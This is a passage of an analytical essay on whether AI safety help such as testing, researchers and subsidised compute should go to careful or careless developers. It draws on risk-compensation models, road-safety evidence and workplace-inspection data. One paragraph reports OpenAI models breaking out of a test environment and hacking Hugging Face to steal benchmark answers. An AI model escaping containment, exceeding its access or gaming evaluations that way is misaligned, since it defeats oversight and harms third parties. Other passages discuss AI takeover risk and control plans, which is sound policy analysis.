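Most breaches combine the two kinds of loss. If the attackers also stole a dangerous model, an emergency team should first help trace the copies and warn the people the thieves could harm, however careless the developer was. Restoring the developer's lost research can wait, or the developer can pay a private firm to do it. The team could therefore prioritise each task separately instead of ranking the company as a whole.

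A government could treat a bailout in the same way. Suppose a developer borrows heavily to buy computing power, loses to its competitors and runs out of money. The owners took that risk in the hope of a profit, so they have a weak claim to a rescue. Hospitals that rely on the developer's models have a much stronger claim, and the government could pay to keep those services running for a few months while the owners lose their investment. It would also have to keep paying the developer's security staff, because dismissing the people who guard the models could endanger everyone else.

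## Whether safety help makes developers take more risk

People who reject blame as a reason for lowering B's priority may still worry that developers will become less careful if they can count on free help. If they did, an institute would have a reason to hold some help back, whoever was at fault.

Suppose an institute gives B a month of testing. If B then cancels a month of its own testing, the outside work has only replaced B's, which economists call *crowding out*. If B tests as much as before but feels safer, and so releases a more capable model or opens it to more people, the effect is called *risk compensation*. In the five-term formula for expected benefit, crowding out lowers $c$, the probability that nobody else would have done the work. Risk compensation raises $p$ or $H$, the probability or size of the harm, after the institute has made its estimate. An allocator who ranks by expected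 benefit should therefore already count both. Neither effect depends on B's record, since a careful developer might respond in the same way.

### A model with one developer

The economist Philip Trammell (2024) shows in *Notes on risk compensation* how strong the second effect can be. In the model, one developer deploys one AI system, which either causes a catastrophe or is safe. $S$ is the amount of safety work that outsiders have done. $C$ is how capable the system is, or how widely the developer deploys it, in units that are each worth the same to the developer. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is

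$$P = e^{-C/S},$$

so it falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth $C + k$, where $k$ is how much better than a catastrophe the developer considers life without the system. The developer chooses $C$ to maximise its expected payoff:

$$e^{-C/S}(C + k).$$

A small increase in $C$ raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of $1/S$. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at $C = S - k$. (If $S$ is less than $k$, it builds nothing.) Putting that choice back into the formula for survival gives

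$$P = e^{k/S - 1}.$$

When $k$ is positive, as it is for anyone who would rather live without AI than die because of it, the probability of survival falls as $S$ rises. If $k = 1$, a developer with one unit of safety work builds nothing, and survival is certain. With two units, it chooses $C = 1$, and the chance of survival is 61%. With four units, it chooses $C = 3$, and the chance is 47%.

The developer overshoots because $k$ stays fixed. Doubling $S$ from 2 to 4 halves the risk that comes with each step in capability, so the developer carries on until $C + k$ has also doubled from 2 to 4. Since $k$ is still 1, $C$ has to triple from 1 to 3, while safety work has only doubled.

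Aeroplanes had a similar history. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and fewer people would die in crashes.

The result depends on $k$. If the developer thinks that life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, $k$ is 0 and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work outsiders do. Safety work can also leave the chance of survival unchanged without the exponential formula. If $P = 1 - C^2/S$ instead, a developer with $k = 0$ always chooses a two-thirds chance of survival.

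With $k = 1$, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as $S$ goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so the developer isn't making a mistake, and by its own standards the help has worked. But the help backfires for everyone who gains less from the system than the developer does, or who cares more about surviving.

### When the developer has no room to speed up

So far $C$ has had no upper limit. A real developer has limited chips and customers, and at some point a bigger or more widely used system costs more than it earns, even if it is perfectly safe. The table keeps $k = 1$ and caps $C$ at 1.

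| Safety work ($S$) | $C$ without a cap | Survival | $C$ with a cap of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 1 | 88% |

Once $S$ reaches 2 (the cap plus $k$), the developer is already doing as much as it wants to, so further safety work can only make the system safer. As $S$ rises, the chance of survival therefore falls and then recovers. Modern aviation is well into the recovery, because airlines would gain very little by flying more recklessly. Trammell doubts that any real cap binds so abruptly, and expects developers to respond slightly to added safety even close to the cap.

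A lot therefore depends on how much developers are holding back for safety. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that they are hardly holding back, in which case safety work can't make them much less cautious. Trammell mostly agreed about 2024, but thought this could well change as systems become more valuable and more dangerous.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to give careless developers lower priority. If B is careless because it ignores danger, it is already near its cap, and help won't lead it to take much more risk. A developer that has delayed a model out of fear has far more room to take on risk in response to help.

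Developers can also misjudge how much the help has achieved. Suppose $k$ is 0 and doubling $S$ allows twice the capability at the same risk, but the developer thinks it allows four times as much. Doubling $S$ from 1 to 2 then cuts the chance of survival from 37% to 14%. An institute can reduce this danger by stating clearly what its reviewers did not test.

The kind of help matters too. Other things being equal, Trammell suggests greatly improving the safety of the system a developer was going to release anyway, rather than that of the more powerful one it is holding back. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may instead have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models, because it makes models more reliable.

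Evaluations don't fit the model neatly, because an evaluator who finds a serious flaw gives the developer a reason to slow down. The same commenter thought much other technical safety research also helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. Such agreement is valuable because otherwise the developer that sees the least risk may press ahead.

### Drivers, racers and patients

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths, because offsetting effects, including more dangerous driving, had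 cancelled virtually the whole benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, and there were more non-fatal accidents.

Most later researchers found a much smaller offset. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) studied 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that regulation prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of Peltzman's result. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found that drivers did take more risk, but that the added risk was far smaller than the protection the devices gave. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no sign of an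 offset.

Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a good test of whether seat belts make drivers careless, because a driver's belt can affect people outside the car only by changing how the driver behaves. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used the fact that American states passed seat belt laws at different times to estimate that each extra percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year. They found no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. They attributed earlier findings to the contrary to people being more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so that belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't make anyone careless.

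Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and deaths outside cars didn't change in most of their analyses. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four analyses linked a switch from a weaker law to one of these stricter laws with more deaths outside cars.

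Some economists still think that drivers compensate a great deal. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a 2006 Brookings study, offers some support, finding that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that researchers who rely on crash tests and accident reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while those who use statewide figures find about 10%. Accident reports leave out everyone who didn't crash, so researchers can't use them to tell whether belted drivers crash more often.

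These studies measure different things, which probably explains a good part of the gap. A belt can halve one person's risk of dying in a crash while a belt law reduces total deaths by much less, because many people already wore belts and some still refuse. Maheshri and Winston accept that the studies measure different things but don't think this explains the gap. Cohen and Einav made a fairer comparison. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, about a quarter to a half of the 5,536 the government expected. Compensation may explain some of the shortfall. Another possible reason is that cautious people are quicker to obey a belt law and had less to gain from it.

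When cars become safer, racing drivers seem to increase their risk-taking more than ordinary drivers do. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that NASCAR, the American stock-car series, suits this research because its cars are similar and its safety equipment is compulsory. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for the idea that NASCAR drivers offset safety gains by driving more recklessly. Accidents rose but total injuries fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), so the offset was only partial. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a later safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. In Formula One the offset may have been complete.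 *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Trammell's cap would explain the difference. A racer who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, while a commuter only saves a few minutes. AI developers with close rivals look more like racers, and outsiders can end up worse off, as the spectators did.

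But unlike a racer's neck restraint, which protects the racer, a review of B's model mostly protects the public. If B bears only a tenth of the harm, the danger to everyone else wasn't restraining it, so reducing that danger shouldn't make B take much more risk. B is more likely to take more risk after a review that lowers its own chance of lawsuits or embarrassment.

Health insurance also protects the person who holds it, so it should give people less reason to look after their health. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer some low-income adults Medicaid, a public insurance programme. Katherine Baicker, Amy Finkelstein and their colleagues found that about two years later, coverage had raised medical spending by roughly a third but had no statistically significant effect on obesity or smoking. They estimated that coverage raised the smoking rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence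 interval from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 13.7. Insurance could therefore have made people somewhat less careful without the study detecting it. The extra spending isn't evidence of carelessness, because careful people may also use more medical care when it is cheaper, just as a careful developer may request more tests when they are free.

### How strongly B would have to respond

In the three-developer example, a month of review cuts B's risk from 5% to 4.5%. The review backfires only if B responds by adding more than 0.5 percentage points of risk. B would cancel the benefit by making its conduct only about 11% more dangerous. Releasing the model to 12% more people might be enough, if the harm grows with the number of users.

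A much weaker response could also change the order. B's first month of review prevents 5 units of harm and C's prevents 4, so B loses first place if it offsets more than a fifth of its benefit and C offsets nothing. If every developer offset the same share, the order would not change. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to rank B lower only if B compensates more than other developers, and nobody has measured how much any developer compensates.

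### Work that companies would have done anyway

A broader argument about crowding out appeared in AI safety circles in September 2026. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, because unsafe models lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation. They should keep spending until another pound on safety earns no more than another pound on capabilities. Suppose B would have spent £10 million on testing, and a charity does £3 million of the same tests for free. B can then spend £7 million on testing, be just as safe, and put the remaining £3 million into more capable models.

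The political part of the argument is that when an AI system fails in public, companies, voters and governments worry more and do more about safety. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort drops off. Outsiders who prevent small failures may only replace the effort those failures would have prompted.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes how a group of OpenAI models broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran then introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident and the weak safeguards on two other models. If an outside team had quietly fixed the flaw the month before, Congress would have had less reason to act.

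This argument still favours some safety work, namely research with little commercial value, ways to verify treaties, and political advocacy. On this view, strong containment is also essential once models could otherwise take control from people. The argument is strongest against giving developers free help with things their customers already demand.

The commercial half of the argument is weaker where a company's losses are smaller than the public's. Suppose a test costs £1 million and would prevent £5 million of expected harm, a tenth of it to B. Running the test would save B only £500,000, so B won't pay for it, and an institute that does isn't replacing B's spending. If the same test would prevent £20 million of harm, it would save B £2 million, and B should run it without the institute's help. An institute can therefore limit crowding out by choosing tests that are worth far more to the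 public than to the developer. Tests for catastrophic risks are good candidates, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Crowding out and risk compensation both take time, which is another reason to help. Trammell notes that a system is safer from the time the safety work is done until its developer adapts. Suppose a review immediately cuts B's risk by 0.5 percentage points, and B's response adds 0.8 points nine months later. B's risk is then 0.5 points lower for nine months and 0.3 points higher for the next three, an average of 0.3 points lower over the year. B would have to keep taking the extra risk for 15 months to cancel the gain, and by then most people would have moved on to another model. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect, since a researcher who sees no response this month may still see one next year.

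Waiting for accidents to persuade governments is dangerous. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argues that it was lucky anyone discovered the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it, partly because Hugging Face had gone public. Another company might keep a similar failure secret, and then it would harm someone without warning others. The first failure that everyone notices could also be irreversible. Even an accident that does persuade governments harms people who never agreed to bear that harm.

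Evaluators can warn of dangers without anyone being harmed if they publish what they find. An institute that worries about losing warning signs therefore has a much better reason to make publication a condition of its help than to withhold the help.

The evidence from road safety is encouraging. Maheshri and Winston report that the American rate of car deaths fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, or about 94% in total. If drivers took more risks because cars and roads were safer, that didn't cancel out the improvement. But carmakers and regulators could learn from thousands of crashes a year, none of which threatened the whole country. People who worry about AI taking control from humans think developers may not get a second attempt.

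### Whether refusing help would deter anyone

An institute could try to prevent carelessness by announcing that it won't help careless developers. Refusing to help B after it has been careless leaves the public worse off, but the announcement could still benefit the public if B believed it and became more careful.

Without any intervention, the three developers would cause 80 units of expected harm. If the institute ranks purely by benefit, 68.5 remain. If it announces a refusal, B ignores it and the institute keeps its word, 73 remain. If the announcement persuades B to cut its risk from 5% to 1%, only 33 remain. With a probability $q$ that B is persuaded, the refusal does better on average when

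$$33q + 73(1 - q) < 68.5,$$

which means that $q$ has to be more than about 11%.

That is quite a low bar, but B has reason to doubt the threat. Once B has been careless, the institute can't undo it, and withholding help means accepting 73 units of harm instead of 68.5. Officials whose job is to protect the public will be tempted to help after all. B's managers can foresee this, and if they do, $q$ falls towards zero. Economists call this the *Samaritan's dilemma*, in which someone who can't bear to withhold help gives others less reason to avoid needing it.

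A smaller penalty is easier to believe. If the institute halves the value it gives to B's months of review, B gets one month instead of two, and 69 units remain, only half a unit more than under a pure ranking by benefit. Officials could probably stick to that penalty, and it would be worthwhile if it had at least a 1.4% chance of making B careful.

However, neither threat would matter much to B, since two months of review are worth far less to it than releasing a model on schedule. Either would matter more to a small company like C, which might not be able to buy the same work elsewhere.

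Governments could more convincingly threaten to withhold things that developers want and the public can do without. These might include a rescue for the owners of a failing developer, free time on a public supercomputer, or an official statement that a model has passed its tests. A government could withhold these from a careless developer and still test the developer's models, so officials would have little reason to back down.

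## Whether careful or careless developers should get the next researcher or unit of compute

The help in these examples has mostly been testing by outsiders. When a safety researcher joins a developer, or a government sells it compute cheaply, the developer decides what the researcher works on or how to use the compute, so its attitude to safety matters even more.

### Ten people at a careless developer

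In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines an AI company that is in a hurry and doesn't take seriously the danger of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Ten of its staff do, but they have little influence, so any precaution they introduce has to use few resources and be easy for colleagues to follow. The company will drop any precaution that makes someone else's job harder.

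Within those limits, the ten can gather evidence of danger that might change the executives' minds, introduce safety measures, and do research on making later models trustworthy. Shlegeris thinks that they could reduce the company's risk substantially and that every major developer should have at least a few such people. In the discussion that followed, Shlegeris usually advised safety staff not to leave a company that had very few of them, but thought one more person would add much less at Anthropic, where many people would already try to introduce reasonable precautions.

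Diminishing returns can favour sending the next researcher to a careless developer. Suppose each doubling of a developer's safety staff prevents the same amount of harm at any developer that follows their advice. The eleventh safety researcher at a careless company would then prevent about 19 times as much harm as the 201st at a careful one, if both companies followed all the advice. If the careful company follows only 90% of it, the next researcher would still prevent more harm at the careless one as long as it follows more than about 5%.

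The researcher's work can also help other companies. Shlegeris suggests that if a careless company leads the field, careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research that the leader can adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are level and some are careless, the safety staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there, because people elsewhere can do the research everyone uses.

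### How much ten people could achieve

Several people who replied to Shlegeris doubted that a careless company would follow even 5% of the advice. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, and that even gathering the necessary information would mean bothering other teams. This commenter also thought ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably achieve little. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. An allocator therefore can't assume that any available researcher would do.

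The company could also shut the ten out by keeping teams from sharing information, no longer hiring people who worry about misalignment, or moving its most important project to a small trusted group. If the ten found evidence of danger, it might forbid them to publish or stop the research. That would remove much of the benefit to the public, though one commenter pointed out that a careless company might also distrust evidence from outside.

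They also disagreed about how much compute the ten would get. Shlegeris had suggested 3% of the company's total. Ten people out of 1,000 researchers would get 1% if compute followed headcount, but supporters of the higher figure expected the team to get more for projects the company could also justify on other grounds. The commenter with experience at Google lowered that 1% to 0.3%, because safety work needs less compute than training large models and the company would value it less. For a developer spending $10 billion a year on compute, the three estimates come to $300 million, $100 million and $30 million.

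Another commenter pointed to OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. The commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised that team, and said OpenAI then failed to provide what it had promised. The lower figures therefore seem more likely at a company that cares less. But the person who proposed 0.3% thought a team there could still do useful work with it, so the stronger objection is that colleagues would ignore the team.

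### What a developer is willing to do

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of willingness to deal with misalignment. The ten people belong in Plan D.

| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
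| D | A small team inside a company | A little compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems take control from people at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The risk falls by an average of 17 percentage points per step from Plan E to Plan A, but the steps may not be equal, and much of the difference may come from the ten years in Plan A. An allocator therefore can't use these numbers to work out the value of ten employees.

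Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. In Plan C, a fairly careful company uses its lead for safety work, while in Plan D the company does little beyond tolerating a small safety team. This supports having safety staff at both kinds of company. It also suggests that a persuasive researcher might help in another way, by moving a company from D to C. Under Plan E there is hardly any safety work to join, so the first step is to make people more willing to do it.

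Shlegeris has since moved towards persuasion too. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Shlegeris still thought that a few employees introducing precautions that require little sacrifice could well be an important source of safety, but had become less enthusiastic about relying on them and more interested in pushing companies to give up more for safety.

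Companies don't always choose the precautions that reduce risk most for their cost. If employees can threaten to resign, they can bargain for the precautions they think matter most. If the company is responding to regulators or the public, it will choose whatever satisfies them, even if that does little for safety. An extra researcher at such a company could spend the year on work that looks good but does little to reduce risk.

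### A model of cheaper compute

Compute differs from a safety researcher in that a developer can easily use it to build a more powerful model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the effects of making compute cheaper. A government could do this with subsidies, and cloud companies already charge some developers less than others.

In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$). It produces

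$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly results grow with compute. The most important number, $\theta$, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

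The developers then compete for a prize worth 1. With two of them, the first wins with probability $q_1 = p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, so one with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer a further $d$. If $\sigma$ is the probability that there is no disaster and $r$ is the price of compute, developer $i$ chooses its two amounts of compute to maximise

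$$u_i = \sigma q_i - (1-\sigma)d - r(X_s + X_p).$$

In the basic version, either developer can cause a disaster. In the other version, only the winner can.

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical and pay the same price, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and less likely if it is smaller. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a developer with four times as much compute for each task doubles its performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by $2^{1-\theta}$. A 90% chance of avoiding one becomes about 93% when $\theta$ is 0.5 and 82% when $\theta$ is 2.

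### Why a large subsidy helps and a small one can hurt

A large enough compute subsidy for just one developer can make the probability of a disaster arbitrarily low, because that developer no longer has to race.

When the two developers are level, raising one's performance by 1% adds about 0.25 percentage points to its chance of winning. When it already has a 90% chance, the same improvement adds only 0.09 points. The leading developer also loses more in a disaster, because it gives up a 90% chance of the prize instead of a 50% chance, plus $d$ in either case. It therefore makes sense for the leader to spend its cheap compute on safety.

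A small subsidy doesn't produce that kind of lead. The developer buys more compute and uses some of it to improve performance, and a higher-performing system is harder to make safe if $\theta$ is high. Its rival may put less effort into safety to keep up.

The table gives the model's solution when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5, $\theta$ is 2, and $d$ is a tenth of the prize. Either developer can cause a disaster, and each starts with a 90% chance of avoiding one.

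| Price paid by the subsidised developer, as a share of its rival's | Its chance of winning | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 56% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 67% | 79.5% |
| 1% | 78% | 81.4% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 84.4% |

With these numbers, a 50% discount makes a disaster slightly more likely, and the discount has to exceed 98% before the public is safer than with no subsidy. A lower $\theta$ would make small subsidies safer. But a government that can afford only a modest discount shouldn't expect the benefits of a huge one.

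### Why favouring the more careful developer can backfire

Developers also differ in how well they turn compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues found that when $\theta$ is high, a subsidy does more for safety if it goes to the developer that is better at this, because it increases that developer's lead and relieves the pressure on it. Subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap and makes both more likely to cut corners on safety. When $\theta$ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, which would otherwise neglect safety as it fell behind. When $\theta$ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.

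They first modelled a difference in carefulness by assuming that one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree strongly enough, the subsidy should go to the one that thinks safety is hard, because its rival is so overconfident that helping it win would be dangerous. If the developers disagree only a little, helping the more careful one often makes a disaster more likely.

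They also defined the careful developer as the one that expects a disaster to harm it more. In many of these cases, helping the less careful developer was better for safety. A careless developer responds more strongly to competition, so if its careful rival gets cheap compute, it cuts corners to keep up. If the careless developer gets the compute instead, it has a little less need to cut corners, and the careful one won't give up as much safety to catch up.

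If the careful developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careless one has an 80% chance, the chance that both avoid one is 76%. Helping the careful developer might raise its chance to 96% but lower the careless one's to 77%, which reduces the combined chance to about 74%. Helping the careless developer might raise its chance to 83% and lower the careful one's to 94%, which increases the combined chance to about 78%. The careful developer has little room to improve, so its rival's reaction outweighs its own gain.

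All of this applies to developers that want to win and value safety only because a disaster would hurt them. Jensen and colleagues note that the argument doesn't cover a developer that cares only about safety, which could use all the extra compute to reduce risk.

### How far to trust the model

Jensen and colleagues mostly analysed two developers, and their model doesn't let anyone join the race or drop out completely, although a subsidy large enough to end the competition might drive the rival out of business or attract a new one. The developers choose only once and know each other's costs. The prize is also fixed, so better performance benefits a developer only by raising its chance of winning. If faster progress were valuable in itself, even an enormous subsidy might not make the leader safe.

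The equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so the researchers solved them by computer for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each result held. The results are therefore patterns found in the model and have not been proved for all values.

Later researchers have built different models instead of testing this one on real developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, more resources can let them spend more on safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This fits the finding that compute is safer with a developer under less pressure, but it leaves open whether a government should choose the careful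 developer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a rival may act less safely after falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han linked falling behind to less safe play, though the link was statistically significant in only one of their two full analyses.

The value of $\theta$ is also unknown and probably varies between types of safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are both safe and capable, so $\theta$ may be low or even negative for them. It is probably higher for precautions against catastrophes that customers never see.

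### When safety work slows only the careful

Some people worry that safety research itself can put careful developers at a disadvantage. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues this from four premises ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe):

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because it attracts investment and helps with research.
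2. Strict safety standards slow a developer down.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong laws, careful developers adopt more new safety standards than reckless ones do.

If researchers invent a time-consuming new precaution, careful developers adopt it and fall behind careless ones. The gap then grows by itself, and a careless developer ends up with the most powerful AI. With less safety research, careful developers would lose less time and could still win through a lucky breakthrough. The research would help if laws made every developer adopt the precaution.

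The second premise has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage to firms that put speed first. But the conclusion depends on how large that disadvantage is.

Suppose a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to build a dangerous kind of AI first, and only the first to build it can cause a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer is first and 30% if the careless one is, or 17.5% overall. A new precaution lowers the 5% to 2%, but it also slows the careful developer down. If the careful developer's chance of being first falls from 50% to 35%, the overall risk rises to 20.2%. If that chance falls only to 48%, the overall risk drops to 16.6%. The precaution raises the overall risk only if it reduces the careful developer's chance of being first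 by more than about five percentage points.

Partial adoption also helps. In the first case, if the careless developer used enough of the new method to cut its figure from 30% to 25%, the total would be 17.0%, just below its starting value. The essay accepts that even the worst developers may adopt some safety research, but argues that financial pressure makes this less likely. It also accepts that customers may prefer safer suppliers, and that a reckless developer may lose time recovering from its failures.

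A precaution doesn't have to make a model less capable. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats safety and capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations and measures the loss of capability by how much they overlap. Under this theory, the rate of loss is zero if the directions are at right angles, 25% if they are at 60 degrees, and 100% if safety lies entirely within capability. The theory assumes that the representations are linear, and it covers only lost capability, not the months a developer spends on testing.

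Rivals may also slow down in response to a careful developer's delay. In Gan's model, if one of the three racing developers almost stops its research on more capable models, the others cut the share of compute they use for that research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% as large as the one from a rule that slowed all three equally.

That result depends on the size of the prize. Gan finds that when one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each developer gets just for surviving. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

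Safety research that everyone can use may also make it easier for developers to hold back. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an equilibrium in which the firms hold back is more likely when safety research progresses faster, partly because the firms can then advance further without danger. But even very fast progress in safety doesn't rule out a race.

These models weaken the case against safety research in general, but they don't justify a slow, expensive precaution that only one developer will use. A researcher at a careful company can avoid much of the problem by making precautions faster and cheaper. This helps a careful developer keep up, and it gives the ten people at a careless one precautions their colleagues might accept.

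### When each developer should get the help

Suppose a careful developer, A, and a careless one, B, both want the next safety researcher. B is the better choice if it has few safety staff, the researcher can get things done there, and B will act on some of their advice. A is better if B would shut the researcher out, or if A would publish a method that B and others would adopt. The size of B's safety team matters a great deal, because the second safety researcher on a team can add far more than the 200th.

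B's greater need is a much weaker reason to choose B when the compute is unrestricted, since B can use it to go faster. A is the better choice if it would spend nearly all of the compute on safety, or if the subsidy would give it a decisive lead. A may also be better if B is wildly overconfident and only the winner's system is dangerous. When A is only slightly more careful and both systems are dangerous, B can be the better choice, because relieving the pressure on B may reduce risk more than making A a little safer. If better performance makes safety much harder and the government can afford only a small subsidy, it should probably help neither.

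A government could change these answers by attaching conditions to its support. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future researchers study contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. The promise would have to cover the developer's total safety effort. If it covered only the subsidised compute, the safety work done with that compute could replace work B would have paid for itself.

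In all these cases, carefulness matters only because it helps predict how a developer will use the help and how its rivals will respond. If A is careful only because its insurer requires it, but will stay careful, it has as strong a claim as a developer with better motives. If B would prevent more harm with the next researcher, A's good record is no reason to send that researcher to A.

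## Whether expected benefit can be estimated well enough to rank by

An allocator choosing between A and B by expected benefit has to predict how much harm its help would prevent at each. The best evidence that this is possible comes from American workplace inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners also have to choose which workplaces to inspect, because they oversee millions but inspect less than 1% of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

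### Inspections chosen by lottery

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA drew up lists of workplaces that had reported the highest injury rates two years earlier. Many local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so OSHA's software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections on injuries. Without it, inspections could look harmful, because inspectors tend to go where injuries are common.

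On average, each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that this was worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost the agency.

The true effect may be smaller. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, in its preplanned analysis, being selected by lottery for inspection reduced injuries by only 3%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The gap is partly because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited about a quarter of those not selected.

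The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest effect of an inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times |

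The simplest rule, which uses four years of injury records, achieves most of the gain. One year's injury rate can be high by chance, and using four years reduces that effect. The alternatives also rank workplaces by number of injuries, whereas OSHA used injuries per 100 workers. The alternatives therefore probably favour large workplaces, where the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries.

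Predicting the effect of an inspection added very little beyond predicting injuries, and it is harder to check. Johnson and colleagues could compare predicted injuries with later injuries at workplaces outside the inspection group, and the predictions explained about 70% of the variation. They couldn't check the predicted effects this way, because nobody can observe how many injuries an inspected workplace would have had without its inspection.

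An AI institute might therefore do well to focus on estimating each developer's risk. But this works only if a review removes a similar share of the risk everywhere, and in the three-developer example it removes twice the share at C that it does at B. OSHA also didn't have to decide whether a second month at one workplace was worth more than a first month at another.

### What AI lacks

The lottery covered 13,251 workplaces, and those that lost it averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year. About a dozen AI developers have safety frameworks, and the harms that worry people most have rarely or never happened.

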